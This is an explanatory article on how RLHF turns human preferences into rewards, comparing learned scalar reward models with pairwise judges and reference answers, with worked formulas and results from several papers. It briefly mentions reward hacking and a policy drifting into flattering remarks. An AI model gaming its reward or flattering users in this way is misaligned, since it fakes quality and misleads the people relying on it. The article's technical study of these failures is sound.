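# Learned reward models and direct pairwise judgement against references in RLHF

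## From human judgements to a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of on a hand-written measure of success. Chatbot developers apply it after a language model has learned to predict text and, usually, after a round of fine-tuning on example answers. People say which of the model's outputs they prefer. The developers turn these judgements into a reward, a number for each output, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The language model in training is called the policy, an output sampled from it during training is a rollout, and the starting model is the reference policy.

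Developers can turn human judgements into a numerical reward by fitting a reward model, a second model that learns from those judgements to predict how good an output is, and using it to score each rollout on its own. They can also have a judge, often itself a language model, compare each rollout directly with something else, such as a stored answer to the same prompt or another rollout. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward measures, including its errors, so the way the reward is produced strongly affects what the policy learns.

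### Why anyone fitted a reward model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the true reward. Such an agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people can grade, which was the original reason for using a learned reward model. Contractors instead watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal, or marked them as impossible to compare. A typical answer took three to five seconds. A neural network learned to predict the answers, and the agent trained on the network's predictions.

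The contractors saw less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments, and each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a backflip, a behaviour that seems hard to specify in a hand-written reward function.

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because they found them easier for people to give than grades in some domains, and just as useful for learning what people want. Zhao (2026) makes the same point about written answers in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. A rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two responses is more accurate. Using comparisons creates a small technical problem, because reinforcement learning needs a number for each output and the data only record which response the rater preferred.

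### Scores from choices

The usual solution is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives every output a score r and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

If A and B have equal scores, the chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. A gap of two points gives 88%, and a gap of three gives 95%. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings similarly predicts how often one will beat the other. Human preferences don't necessarily follow a single scale, but assuming they do makes the scores easy to fit.

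To build the reward model, developers typically take a language model and add a final layer that outputs one number. For each recorded comparison they compute

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and adjust the model to make the loss smaller. Suppose the model currently puts A one point above B. If the human chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, and the adjustment is mild. If the human chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and the push on the two scores is 2.7 times as strong. Repeated over thousands of pairs, this is ordinary logistic regression on differences between scores. Human labels contain slips as well, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Without the allowance, the formula implies that people almost never err on a lopsided pair, whereas in practice they sometimes press the wrong button.

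The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Adding five points to the score of every answer to a given prompt leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Zhao proves this and concludes that nobody should read a raw score as an absolute measure of quality. For example, a score of 3 for a poem and 2 for an email doesn't mean the poem is better written.

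A Bradley–Terry reward model trains on pairs of outputs but scores each output separately. During training, the model gives each output in a pair a number, and the loss subtracts one number from the other. After training, the model takes one output and returns one number, so it is called a scalar reward model. Judging an output alone, on a scale, is called pointwise scoring. *IRPM* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry loss lets developers use large stores of pairwise data to train a pointwise scorer.

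A pairwise judge, by contrast, compares two outputs directly. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, defines a pointwise model as a function that maps a prompt and one response to a score, and a pairwise model as one that maps a prompt and two responses to the preferred response. Ranking with a pairwise model requires repeated comparisons. A pairwise judge may also change its verdict when the two outputs swap places, which is known as position bias. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which covers reward models for visual generation, reports substantial inconsistency of this kind, worst among the smaller models it evaluated. A scalar reward model has other faults, but it cannot have position bias because it scores each response separately.

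### Training the policy

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. In an earlier attempt at RLHF for language models, labellers had favoured summaries that the researchers thought poor, so this team at OpenAI trained its labellers closely and kept checking them. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Even careful people disagree on about a quarter of such pairs, which is useful context when a reward model's accuracy looks low.

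The labellers compared summaries from the current policy, from the initial policy and other baselines, and from the authors of the posts, who had written their own. The researchers fitted a scalar reward model to the choices and then trained the policy to maximise

R = r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here r(y) is the reward model's score for the summary y, π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to that summary, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference policy gives to it. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference policy, and β sets the size of the penalty. With β at 0.1, for example, a summary that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 points. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar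 to those the reward model saw in training, because the model's scores can be badly wrong on other outputs.

Zhao shows that the optimal policy for this objective is the reference policy with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If β is 1 and one answer scores a point above another, the odds between them shift by a factor of 2.7 in favour of the higher-scoring answer. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference, and a β near zero concentrates probability on the top-scoring outputs. RLHF in this form therefore reweights outputs the starting model could already produce.

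The summaries that posters wrote of their own posts are an early case of reference answers, which are stored responses to the same prompt against which an output can be compared. (They are unrelated to the reference policy.) Stiennon and colleagues included them among the summaries that labellers compared, and later shifted the reward model's scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. They also compared the finished policies' summaries with them. A policy with 1.3 billion parameters had a win rate of 61%, meaning that labellers preferred its summary to the human one in 61% of comparisons. The win rate was 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Length accounted for some of the policies' advantage, and correcting for it lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's win rate by about five points, to around 65%. During the policy's training,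 the reward model was given only the post and one new summary, without a reference answer.

### From reward to advantage

Training algorithms use the advantage, which is how much better a rollout did than expected, to decide whether to make that rollout more or less likely. The reward alone is not enough, because a score of 2 is better than expected on a prompt where the policy usually gets 1, but worse than expected where it usually gets 3. A positive advantage raises the rollout's probability and a negative one lowers it, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

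The algorithms differ in how they estimate the expected reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Stiennon and colleagues used, trains an extra network alongside the policy to predict the reward, and limits the size of each update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't use the extra network. It samples several rollouts for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, and usually divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. If four rollouts score 3, 2, 2 and 1, the average is 2 and the advantages before that division are +1, 0, 0 and −1. Adding ten points to all four scores would leave the advantages unchanged, so it doesn't matter here that the Bradley–Terry scale has no fixed zero.

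GRPO also makes scoring resemble comparison, because even when a reward model scores each rollout separately, the update depends on how each score compares with the others. A pairwise judge can supply the same kind of signal if it compares the rollouts with one another and each rollout's win rate is used as its reward. For example, four rollouts that win three, two, one and none of their three comparisons get rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which puts the first two above the average of 0.5 and the last two below it. These rewards don't reflect the margin of each win, so when the judge is consistent, a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

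Comparing every pair also takes more judgements than pointwise scoring, which needs only one per rollout. A group of four requires 6 pairwise judgements and a group of sixteen requires 120, or twice as many if the judge reads each pair in both orders. Using a fixed reference or only a few partners reduces the number, but *Think Before You Score* argues that the reward then depends on which partners the developer happened to select. It instead trains the reward model on pairs and uses it to score each rollout separately.

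### Direct preference optimization

One popular method has "direct" in its name and is easily mistaken for direct judgement. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses human comparisons without a separate reward model. Zhao derives it from the ideal policy described above. If the best policy for a reward r is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β), then one can run the formula backwards and ask for which reward a given policy would be the best. The answer is

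r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

In a comparison between two answers to the same prompt the constant cancels, so this expression can go straight into the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(β · log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)))

Minimising the DPO loss raises the policy's odds of giving the chosen answer over the rejected one, relative to the reference policy's odds, and gives the most weight to pairs where the policy has not yet made that shift. Training requires neither a fitted reward model nor sampled rollouts. However, Zhao notes that DPO trains only on the stored comparisons unless somebody collects new ones. If the policy starts to end every answer with a flattering remark halfway through training, and the stored pairs contain nothing of the kind, it gets no feedback on the habit. A judge that scores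 or compares fresh rollouts can at least mark the remark down.

### Three choices in one

Choosing between learned reward models and direct comparison involves three separate choices. The first is whether to train the judge on human labels or prompt a language model to evaluate outputs, which makes it an LLM judge. The second is whether the judge reads one output at a time or two. The third is what the output is judged against, if anything. This may be a reference answer, another rollout, or a reference set, meaning several texts that together represent good work.

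Nearly every combination is possible. Developers can train an LLM judge on preference data and have it deliver its verdict as text, often after written reasoning, and the result is a generative reward model. *IRPM* sorts these into pointwise, pairwise and listwise kinds, the last of which judge a whole list of outputs together. Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, describe an awkward trade-off between the first two. Pairwise judges suffer from a mismatch between how they train and how developers then use them, while pointwise ones ordinarily need expensive absolute ratings. Their remedy, like that of *IRPM*, is to train a generative judge on pairs and have it score outputs singly, much as the Bradley–Terry loss does for scalar models. The main methods sort as follows:

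| Method | Trained on human labels? | Outputs read at once | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Yes | One | Nothing |
| Pointwise generative reward model | Yes | One | Nothing |
| Pairwise generative reward model | Yes | Two | Another rollout or a reference answer |
| LLM judge, grading singly | No | One | Nothing |
| LLM judge with a reference answer | No | Two, one of them the reference | A reference answer |
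| LLM judge across rollouts | No | Two | Other rollouts |
| Word-overlap score such as ROUGE | No | One, beside the reference | A reference answer or reference set |

Many experiments change several design choices at once, which makes it hard to know which change caused the result. Stiennon and colleagues found that optimising their reward model gave summaries that people judged better than those from optimising ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. This is good evidence against ROUGE but weak evidence against using references, because the reward model differed from ROUGE in two ways: it learned from human choices, and it needed no reference text. An LLM judge that compared summaries with the same references by meaning, rather than by shared wording, might have done much better than ROUGE.

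The choice of baseline causes a similar problem. Jian and colleagues report that their judge improved on the untrained models it started from by an average of 8.7%, in relative terms, on two benchmarks for reward models. This is evidence about whether training a judge helps. Policies trained on its scores improved by 13.6% over the same policies before RLHF, which shows that the reward is usable but not whether a pairwise reward would have done as well. A prompted judge may also be far larger than the reward model it is compared with, so a better policy may be due more to the judge's size than to pairwise comparison. To isolate the effect of comparison, an experimenter would have to keep the same underlying model, human labels and budget, and change only whether the judge is given one output or two.

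## The case for a learned reward model

A reward model lets developers collect human judgements once and reuse them on as many rollouts as they sample. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a reward model trained on 82,000 preference pairs scored eight rollouts for each of 128 prompts at every training step. Over about 800 steps, that comes to some 820,000 scores for one policy, and the team used the same reward model for several policies.

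Each score also takes little compute. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) puts it at the equivalent of generating one token, which is a word or piece of a word. A judge that generates an explanation before its verdict can use hundreds of tokens.

A learned reward model's scores are always consistent. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C, whereas a pairwise judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Human preferences may not be this consistent either. Scores also carry more detail than wins and losses. Suppose three rollouts score 3.0, 2.9 and 0.5. Their average is 2.13, so training reinforces the first two almost equally and strongly discourages the third. If a pairwise judge ranks them in the same order, their win rates are 1, 0.5 and 0. The second rollout is then exactly average and gets no reinforcement, although it is nearly as good as the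 first. This benefit depends on the scores being well spread, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that pointwise scores squeezed each group into about a quarter of the reward range.

Developers can test a reward model before they train anything on it. RewardBench, a common test, has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and counts how often the model scores the better one higher. The same test works for a prompted LLM judge, but developers who own the reward model can also act on the result by adding training pairs that target a weakness or by training a larger model. They can also add its scores to other rewards. Learned reward models are still used where no program can check the answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), for example, uses one as the main reward for open-ended tasks.

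### Ratings or choices

A scalar reward model computes its score with a linear final layer. The language model turns the text it has read into a list of several thousand numbers, and the layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results. Developers apply the layer at the end of the response, where the network has read everything, and train the whole network.

The Bradley–Terry loss fits this network to choices. The alternative is regression, which fits it to ratings. People grade each output on a fixed scale, and the loss is the squared error:

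loss = (r(y) − rating)²

If a person rated an answer 3 out of 4 and the model predicts 2.2, the squared-error loss is 0.64. Regression ties the scores to a scale whose points have stated meanings, while the Bradley–Terry loss constrains only the differences between scores.

For years, public datasets contained either ratings or pairwise preferences, but not both, so nobody could say which was the better training target. *HelpSteer2-Preference* collected both for the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated two responses to each prompt for helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose the better one, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and explained why. They could not declare a tie. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most. They discarded pairs where even those three were far apart or averaged out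 to no preference, which left 6,766 pairs for training.

Ratings and choices largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of a preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the choices contain distinctions that a five-point scale misses.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also tried to use the strength of each preference. Write Δ for r(chosen) − r(rejected), and m for the strength, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). They compared

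regular loss = −log σ(Δ)

margin loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled loss = −m · log σ(Δ)

Take a pair that people marked "much better" and that the model already orders correctly by one point. The regular loss is 0.31. The margin loss is 2.13, because it demands a gap of about three points and penalizes the model for falling short. The scaled loss is 0.94, exactly as if the pair appeared three times in the data. All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and they scored as follows on RewardBench:

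| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, regular | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |
| Pairwise, naming the better response | 90.0 |
| Pairwise, with a written justification | 88.1 |

Regression and the best Bradley–Terry loss perform about equally well on RewardBench. Small gaps in the table mean little, because sampling error alone is around half a point with about 3,000 test pairs, and the researchers picked each model's best checkpoint by its RewardBench score.

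Their own recipe trained on ratings first and then continued on choices with the scaled loss, which gave 93.7. The reverse order gave 92.2. When they derived the choices from the ratings instead of using the ones people had made, the second stage added nothing (92.9), which supports the idea that the two kinds of label hold different information. They got the last gain by extrapolation, extending the second stage's change to the network's weights by about half.

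The pairwise rows allow a nearly controlled comparison between reading one output and reading two, since the starting model and the human labels are nearly the same. The regular Bradley–Terry model, which reads one output at a time, scored 1.5 points higher. However, these pairwise judges learned by imitating labels or short human explanations. Later pairwise judges learn to reason through reinforcement learning and do considerably better.

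The finished reward model was also good enough to train on. Arena Hard has 500 difficult user requests, and an LLM judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model. Training with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that here compared each rollout with three others, raised the policy's Arena Hard score from 55.7 to 85.0. DPO on the same preference pairs reached at most 52.9, below the starting model. Scoring fresh rollouts therefore produced a far better policy than training on the stored pairs, although the reward model had also learned from the ratings. The algorithm also mattered a great deal, since PPO with the same reward model reached only 58.6.

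### A large pipeline: Nemotron-Cascade

*Nemotron-Cascade*, which NVIDIA released in December 2025, shows what a scalar reward model does in a full training pipeline. The policies were reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and RLHF was the first of several reinforcement learning stages. Later stages covered instruction following, mathematics and programming, where the reward came mostly from automatic checks.

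About 46,000 of the 82,000 preference pairs came from two public datasets of human judgements. The team generated others with language models. One model rewrote a prompt to be slightly off topic, and a strong model answered the rewritten prompt. The team used that answer as the rejected response and paired it with a weaker model's answer to the original prompt. The rejected response was fluent but answered the wrong prompt, which made the pair hard to judge on polish alone. Asking strong models directly for subtly wrong answers didn't work.

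The reward model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with a linear output layer, trained with the standard Bradley–Terry loss. Training took a single pass through the data in batches of 256 pairs, or about 320 updates, and longer training gave worse results. The model scored 95.2 on RewardBench, against 92.0 for a 7-billion-parameter version. The smaller models' scores depended more on a response's style than on its overall quality. Starting from a version of the same model already trained on 15 million preference pairs didn't help, with a RewardBench score of 94.1.

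Wang, Lee and colleagues trained the policy with GRPO, using a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and responses of up to 12,000 tokens. They dropped the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. They gave the reward model only the final answer, not the reasoning that led to it. If a response to an English prompt contained words in another language, its reward was the lowest score in the batch minus 10.

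They also took their prompts from the reward model's training data, because prompts unlike those often made training unstable. They left out mathematics and competitive programming, where the reward model was less reliable than an automatic check. In an early experiment, leaving the mathematics prompts in lowered the score on a competition mathematics test by 2%.

Arena Hard scores rose by 18 to 20 points, to between 90 and 93. Scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose by 9 to 11 points even though RLHF had used no programming prompts. The team attributes this gain to shorter and less repetitive reasoning. But scores on IFEval, which tests explicit instructions such as word limits, fell by 12 to 21 points. One of the team's explanations is that the reward model gave higher scores to qualities people like, even where they conflicted with the literal instruction.

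To repair this in the dedicated reasoning models, the team combined the reward model with a program that checks instructions:

reward = 1 + σ(z) if the response follows every instruction, and 0 otherwise

Here z is the reward model's score after subtracting the group's average and dividing by its spread. A response that breaks any instruction gets a reward of 0, and one that follows them all gets between 1 and 2, depending on its quality. Over all the stages, the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 56.2 to 81.9 on IFEval and fell from 93.1 to 89.5 on Arena Hard.

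This is good evidence that a scalar reward model can work in the RLHF stage of a competitive pipeline. It doesn't show that a pairwise reward would have done worse, because the team didn't report trying one. The reward model's size also affected the results. In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the 72-billion-parameter reward model gave the best Arena Hard results, while the smallest one pushed the policy towards longer answers. Reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but the highest-scoring one did not always produce the best policy.

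### Learning from pairs, scoring singly

A scalar reward model cannot reason before it gives a score. *IRPM* is designed to add reasoning while still scoring one answer at a time. Its judge reads an answer, writes a critique and then gives a score from 0 to 10. During training, the judge evaluates the chosen and rejected answers from a human-labelled pair separately, four times each. An evaluation earns +1 if its score falls on the correct side of the other answer's average, and −1 otherwise.

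Suppose the chosen answer gets scores of 8, 7, 6 and 5, for an average of 6.5, and the rejected answer gets 7, 6, 5 and 4, for an average of 5.5. The chosen answer's 8, 7 and 6 are above 5.5 and earn +1, while its 5 earns −1. The rejected answer's 6, 5 and 4 are below 6.5 and earn +1, while its 7 earns −1. GRPO then makes the critiques and scores that earned +1 more likely. If people marked the chosen answer as much better, its scores have to exceed the rejected answer's average by a full point. The researchers also tried rewarding larger gaps directly, but the scores went to the extremes and training collapsed.

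One study compared several methods using the same 32-billion-parameter model and the same 21,000 human-judged pairs. Averaged over two benchmarks for reward models, the scalar models scored 68.9 (regression) and 71.6 (Bradley–Terry). IRPM, which writes out its reasoning but reads one answer at a time, scored 77.1, and a pairwise generative judge scored 77.7. The pairwise judge did better on one benchmark (84.3 against 79.6) and IRPM on the other (74.6 against 71.1). These results suggest that most of the scalar models' deficit came from their lack of written reasoning and their training, and little from reading one answer at a time. In a second test, with an 8-billion-parameter model and matched training budgets, the pairwise judge led by 0.9 to 1.9 points.

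The best published pairwise judge of the same size averaged 81.8 over four benchmarks, compared with 77.2 for IRPM. Averaging eight scores for each answer raised IRPM's result to 81.4 but took eight times as many evaluations. It also reduced exact ties, a problem with scoring on a short scale, from 8.2% of pairs to 0.47%.

IRPM saves the most during policy training. For a group of eight rollouts it needs eight evaluations, while RRM, a pairwise judge that compares each rollout with four others, needs 32. For 100 candidates, comparing every pair would take nearly 5,000 judgements. The researchers also timed IRPM against a Bradley–Terry model and RM-R1, another pairwise judge, all built on the same 32-billion-parameter model:

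| Reward model | Training the reward model (hours) | Training the policy (hours) | Scoring time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 21 | 38 | 133 |
| IRPM | 82 | 47 | 210 |
| RM-R1 (pairwise) | 60 | 108 | 560 |

IRPM takes longer to train than the pairwise judge, but the first policy run saves more than that extra time, and every later run saves another 61 hours. The plain Bradley–Terry model still takes by far the least time.

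Training with IRPM as the reward raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's score on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, from 47.9% to 54.0%. The same policy scored lower when trained with RRM or a scalar reward model. Beating RM-R1 required averaging four IRPM scores per rollout, which raised the policy's score to 56.6% but used as much compute as the pairwise judges. These questions have definite answers, so the result is little evidence of how well IRPM would work for essays or stories.

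### Does a score mean the same thing on every prompt?

Critics of absolute scores object that the same score can mean different things on different prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss permits this because it compares only answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores leaves the loss unchanged. On RewardBench, scores from the best *HelpSteer2-Preference* model ran from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds that such scores make it hard to set a threshold for an acceptable answer. IRPM uses a written scale from 0 to 10, but its training also compares only answers to the same prompt.

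In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested whether a score threshold carries over from one dataset to another, using six existing reward models, three trained on choices and three on ratings. For five of the six, a threshold set to keep the top 30% of responses in half of one dataset kept between 46% and 60% of those in a second dataset. Some of that increase may reflect better responses in the second dataset.

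The scores were still useful for comparing answers to different prompts. When the researchers pooled the answers to 378 prompts and kept the highest-scoring 30%, the selected answers had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33 out of 4, against 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's typical score, which changes no ranking within a prompt, lowered the average rating of the selected answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. So even the models trained on choices had learned something useful about differences between prompts, although their loss didn't require it, presumably because many signs of a good answer are the same across prompts.

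Ratings give more reliable scores across prompts. In a matched experiment with small models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that models trained by regression selected answers rated 0.18 points higher than those selected by models trained with Bradley–Terry. Another way to make scores more reliable across prompts is to have people compare answers to different prompts, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) defends on theoretical grounds. A third is to label some answers as good, normal or bad. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* did this with a 32-billion-parameter model and lost almost no ranking accuracy (73.9 against 74.2).

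Defenders of reward models can reply that policy training doesn't need a common scale across prompts. According to *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), GRPO "never needs such a scale". GRPO compares each rollout only with others for the same prompt, so an offset shared by all of a prompt's rewards cancels, and dividing by the group's spread also removes any stretching of the scale.

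This reply is correct for shifts that affect every answer to a prompt equally. Similarly, when comparing training runs, if two policies answer the same prompts and the same reward model scores both, each prompt's offset cancels in the difference between their average scores, but not if the prompts or the reward models differ.

GRPO removes a bonus that the reward model gives equally to every response to a prompt, but applying different standards to different prompts can still change the order of the answers within a group. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* tested a widely used reward model on matched prompts and found that it scored the same response higher under the white and male versions. The bonus was larger for responses that the policy had written for those versions, so some of it can remain after GRPO and teach the policy to answer the versions differently.

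Dividing by the spread can also cause problems. Scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99 give the same advantages as 3, 2, 2 and 1, so when the rollouts are almost equally good, small errors in the reward model can produce a full-sized update.

If GRPO discards all comparisons between prompts, having scores that are comparable across prompts is no reason to prefer a reward model to a pairwise judge during policy training. Such scores still matter for other tasks, such as choosing which answers to keep as training data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues recommend Bradley–Terry models for RLHF but regression models for choosing training data, because regression scores support a fixed threshold.

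## The case for judging outputs against a fixed reference answer

A reward model's scores have no natural zero, and a judge that grades answers out of ten needs a standard for what counts as a seven. A stored answer to the same prompt provides a fixed point of comparison. The reward is then the probability that the rollout is better than the reference, so 0.5 means the two are equally good. Comparing each rollout in a group of eight with the reference takes 8 judgements, while comparing every pair of rollouts takes 28.

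### Pairwise-RL

*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes Pairwise-RL, a ByteDance method that uses pairwise judgement both to train the judge and to reward the policy. The judge is a generative reward model trained on about 262,000 human comparisons. It is given a prompt and two responses, and answers yes or no when asked whether one response is better than the other. Training raises the probability of the word that matches the human's choice. The researchers chose this format because a language model can already answer questions in words, whereas a scalar reward model has to learn a new output layer.

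To reduce position bias, Xu and colleagues put every pair into the judge's training batch in both orders and add a small penalty:

penalty = 0.1 × (p(yes | is A better than B?) − p(no | is B better than A?))²

Both probabilities express the same verdict, so any difference between them is due to the order or the wording. The researchers correct for what remains when they compute the reward:

reward = ½ × [p(yes | is the rollout better than the reference?) + p(no | is the reference better than the rollout?)]

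If the judge gives the rollout a 0.80 chance in one order and 0.60 in the other, the reward is their average, 0.70. If the rollout and the reference are identical, the judge gets the same question in both orders. The probabilities of yes and no add up to one, so the reward is exactly 0.5.

Averaging the two orders doesn't remove all of the bias. Suppose the rollout's score is two points above the reference's, which should give a win probability of 0.88, and being shown first adds one point to an answer's score. The judge then gives 0.95 in one order and 0.73 in the other, for an average of 0.84. After averaging, a constant bias like this still pulls rewards towards 0.5, but it can't change the winner or reverse the order of two rollouts.

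Xu and colleagues compared the judge with a scalar reward model on human-labelled pairs, using a fairly small base model for both:

| Test pairs | Pairwise, one order | Pairwise, other order | Pairwise, averaged | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In domain | 0.683 | 0.684 | 0.695 | 0.658 |
| Out of domain | 0.744 | 0.705 | 0.744 | 0.709 |

The two models scored about the same on RewardBench, at roughly 0.91. Almost a third of the judge's in-domain lead came from averaging over the two response orders, and on the out-of-domain pairs it did no better than the scalar model in one of those orders. The models differ in how they answer as well as in how many responses they read, since the judge answers in words and the scalar model through a linear layer, so the table can't show how much of the gain is due to comparison.

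The policy isn't given the reference answer, which complicates PPO. PPO's value network can't predict the probability of a win well without the reference, but if it is given the reference, its predictions depend on information the policy doesn't have. Xu and colleagues tried both options on a smaller model. Giving the value network the reference produced a policy that scored two to three points higher in five of six skill areas and slightly lower in instruction following. GRPO has no value network, so it doesn't have this problem.

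In the main experiment, a 70-billion-parameter policy trained with Pairwise-RL scored 52.3 overall on ByteDance's internal tests, against 50.9 with ordinary PPO, and improved in six of seven areas. On eight public benchmarks, it scored higher on six and lower on two. The largest gains were on KOR-Bench, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules (50.2 to 54.2), and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (52.1 to 55.1), while the programming score on LiveCodeBench fell from 47.4 to 45.9. Xu and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the 1.4-point overall lead is encouraging but modest evidence. They attribute the reasoning gains mainly to less reward hacking.

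### The same order with different spacing

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rollout y beats a reference y* is

P(y beats y*) = σ(r(y) − r(y*))

For any one prompt, the reference's score r(y*) is a fixed number. The function σ always rises as its input rises, so whichever of two rollouts has the higher score also has the higher win probability. A fixed reference therefore leaves the order of the rollouts unchanged and alters only the distances between their rewards. With four rollouts that score 2 below the reference, level with it, 2 above it and 4 above it, the rewards and the resulting GRPO advantages are:

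| Score minus reference's score | Win probability | Advantage from the score | Advantage from the win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | −1.34 | −1.47 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.34 | 1.06 |

The evenly spaced scores become unevenly spaced win probabilities. A rollout two points above the reference gets 0.38 more reward than one level with it, but the next two points add only 0.10. The two best rollouts therefore get more similar advantages than they would from the raw scores.

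The new spacing can change which policy has the higher average reward, even though it never changes the order of two outputs. If one policy always scores 2 above the reference, and another matches the reference half the time and scores 6 above it the other half, the second has the higher average score, 3 against 2. But its average win probability is lower, 0.75 against 0.88. Below the reference the effect reverses, and a policy that sometimes matches the reference can have a higher average reward than one that always falls slightly short.

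A developer with a scalar reward model can get this reward without a pairwise judge by scoring the reference once, subtracting that score from each rollout's score and applying σ. Xu and colleagues give this formula themselves. The conversion also works in reverse, so a win probability of 0.88 corresponds to a score gap of log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. If human preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, a pairwise judge can improve on this calculation only by estimating the score gap more accurately, which is plausible when it sees the two texts side by side. If they don't fit the model, a pairwise judge may also express preferences that no set of scores can.

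### What saturation does to training

Win probabilities saturate, meaning they flatten out near 0 and 1, and Xu and colleagues regard this as a benefit. Suppose that two rollouts score 4 and 5 points above the reference on an easy prompt, and 0 and 1 above it on a harder one. The gap is one point on both prompts, but the win probabilities are 0.982 and 0.993 on the easy prompt, a difference of 0.011, and 0.500 and 0.731 on the harder one, a difference of 0.231. Under PPO, where the advantage is roughly the reward minus a prediction, the harder prompt has about twenty times as much influence on the relative probabilities of the two rollouts. Training therefore changes the policy less on prompts where it already wins, and very high scores there add less reward.

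However, saturation also occurs when the policy scores far below the reference. If the rollouts score 5 and 4 points below it, the difference is again 0.011. Training then gives little weight to the prompts where the policy is weakest, though it may have the most to learn from them.

GRPO removes much of this weighting because it divides by the spread of the group's rewards. In a group of the example's two rollouts, the advantages are +1 and −1 on both prompts. The difference of 0.011 on the easy prompt therefore counts as much as the difference on the other prompt, even if it is only an error by the judge. Larger groups keep only the uneven spacing between their rewards. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division, which restores the weighting.

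A judge that reports only a win or a loss saturates more abruptly. If all the rollouts in a group beat the reference, or all lose to it, they get the same reward and the group provides no training signal. With eight independent rollouts, this happens in fewer than 1% of groups if each rollout has a 50% chance of winning, but in about two thirds of groups if each has a 95% chance. A reference therefore becomes less useful as the policy starts to beat it consistently, and a reference the policy can never beat provides no signal at any point in training.

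### How good the reference should be

Xu and colleagues didn't ask people to write their references. They sampled n responses to each prompt from the policy's starting model and kept the best one, then trained a smaller policy with different values of n:

| Reference | Overall score of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| A single sample | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 41.1 |
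| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

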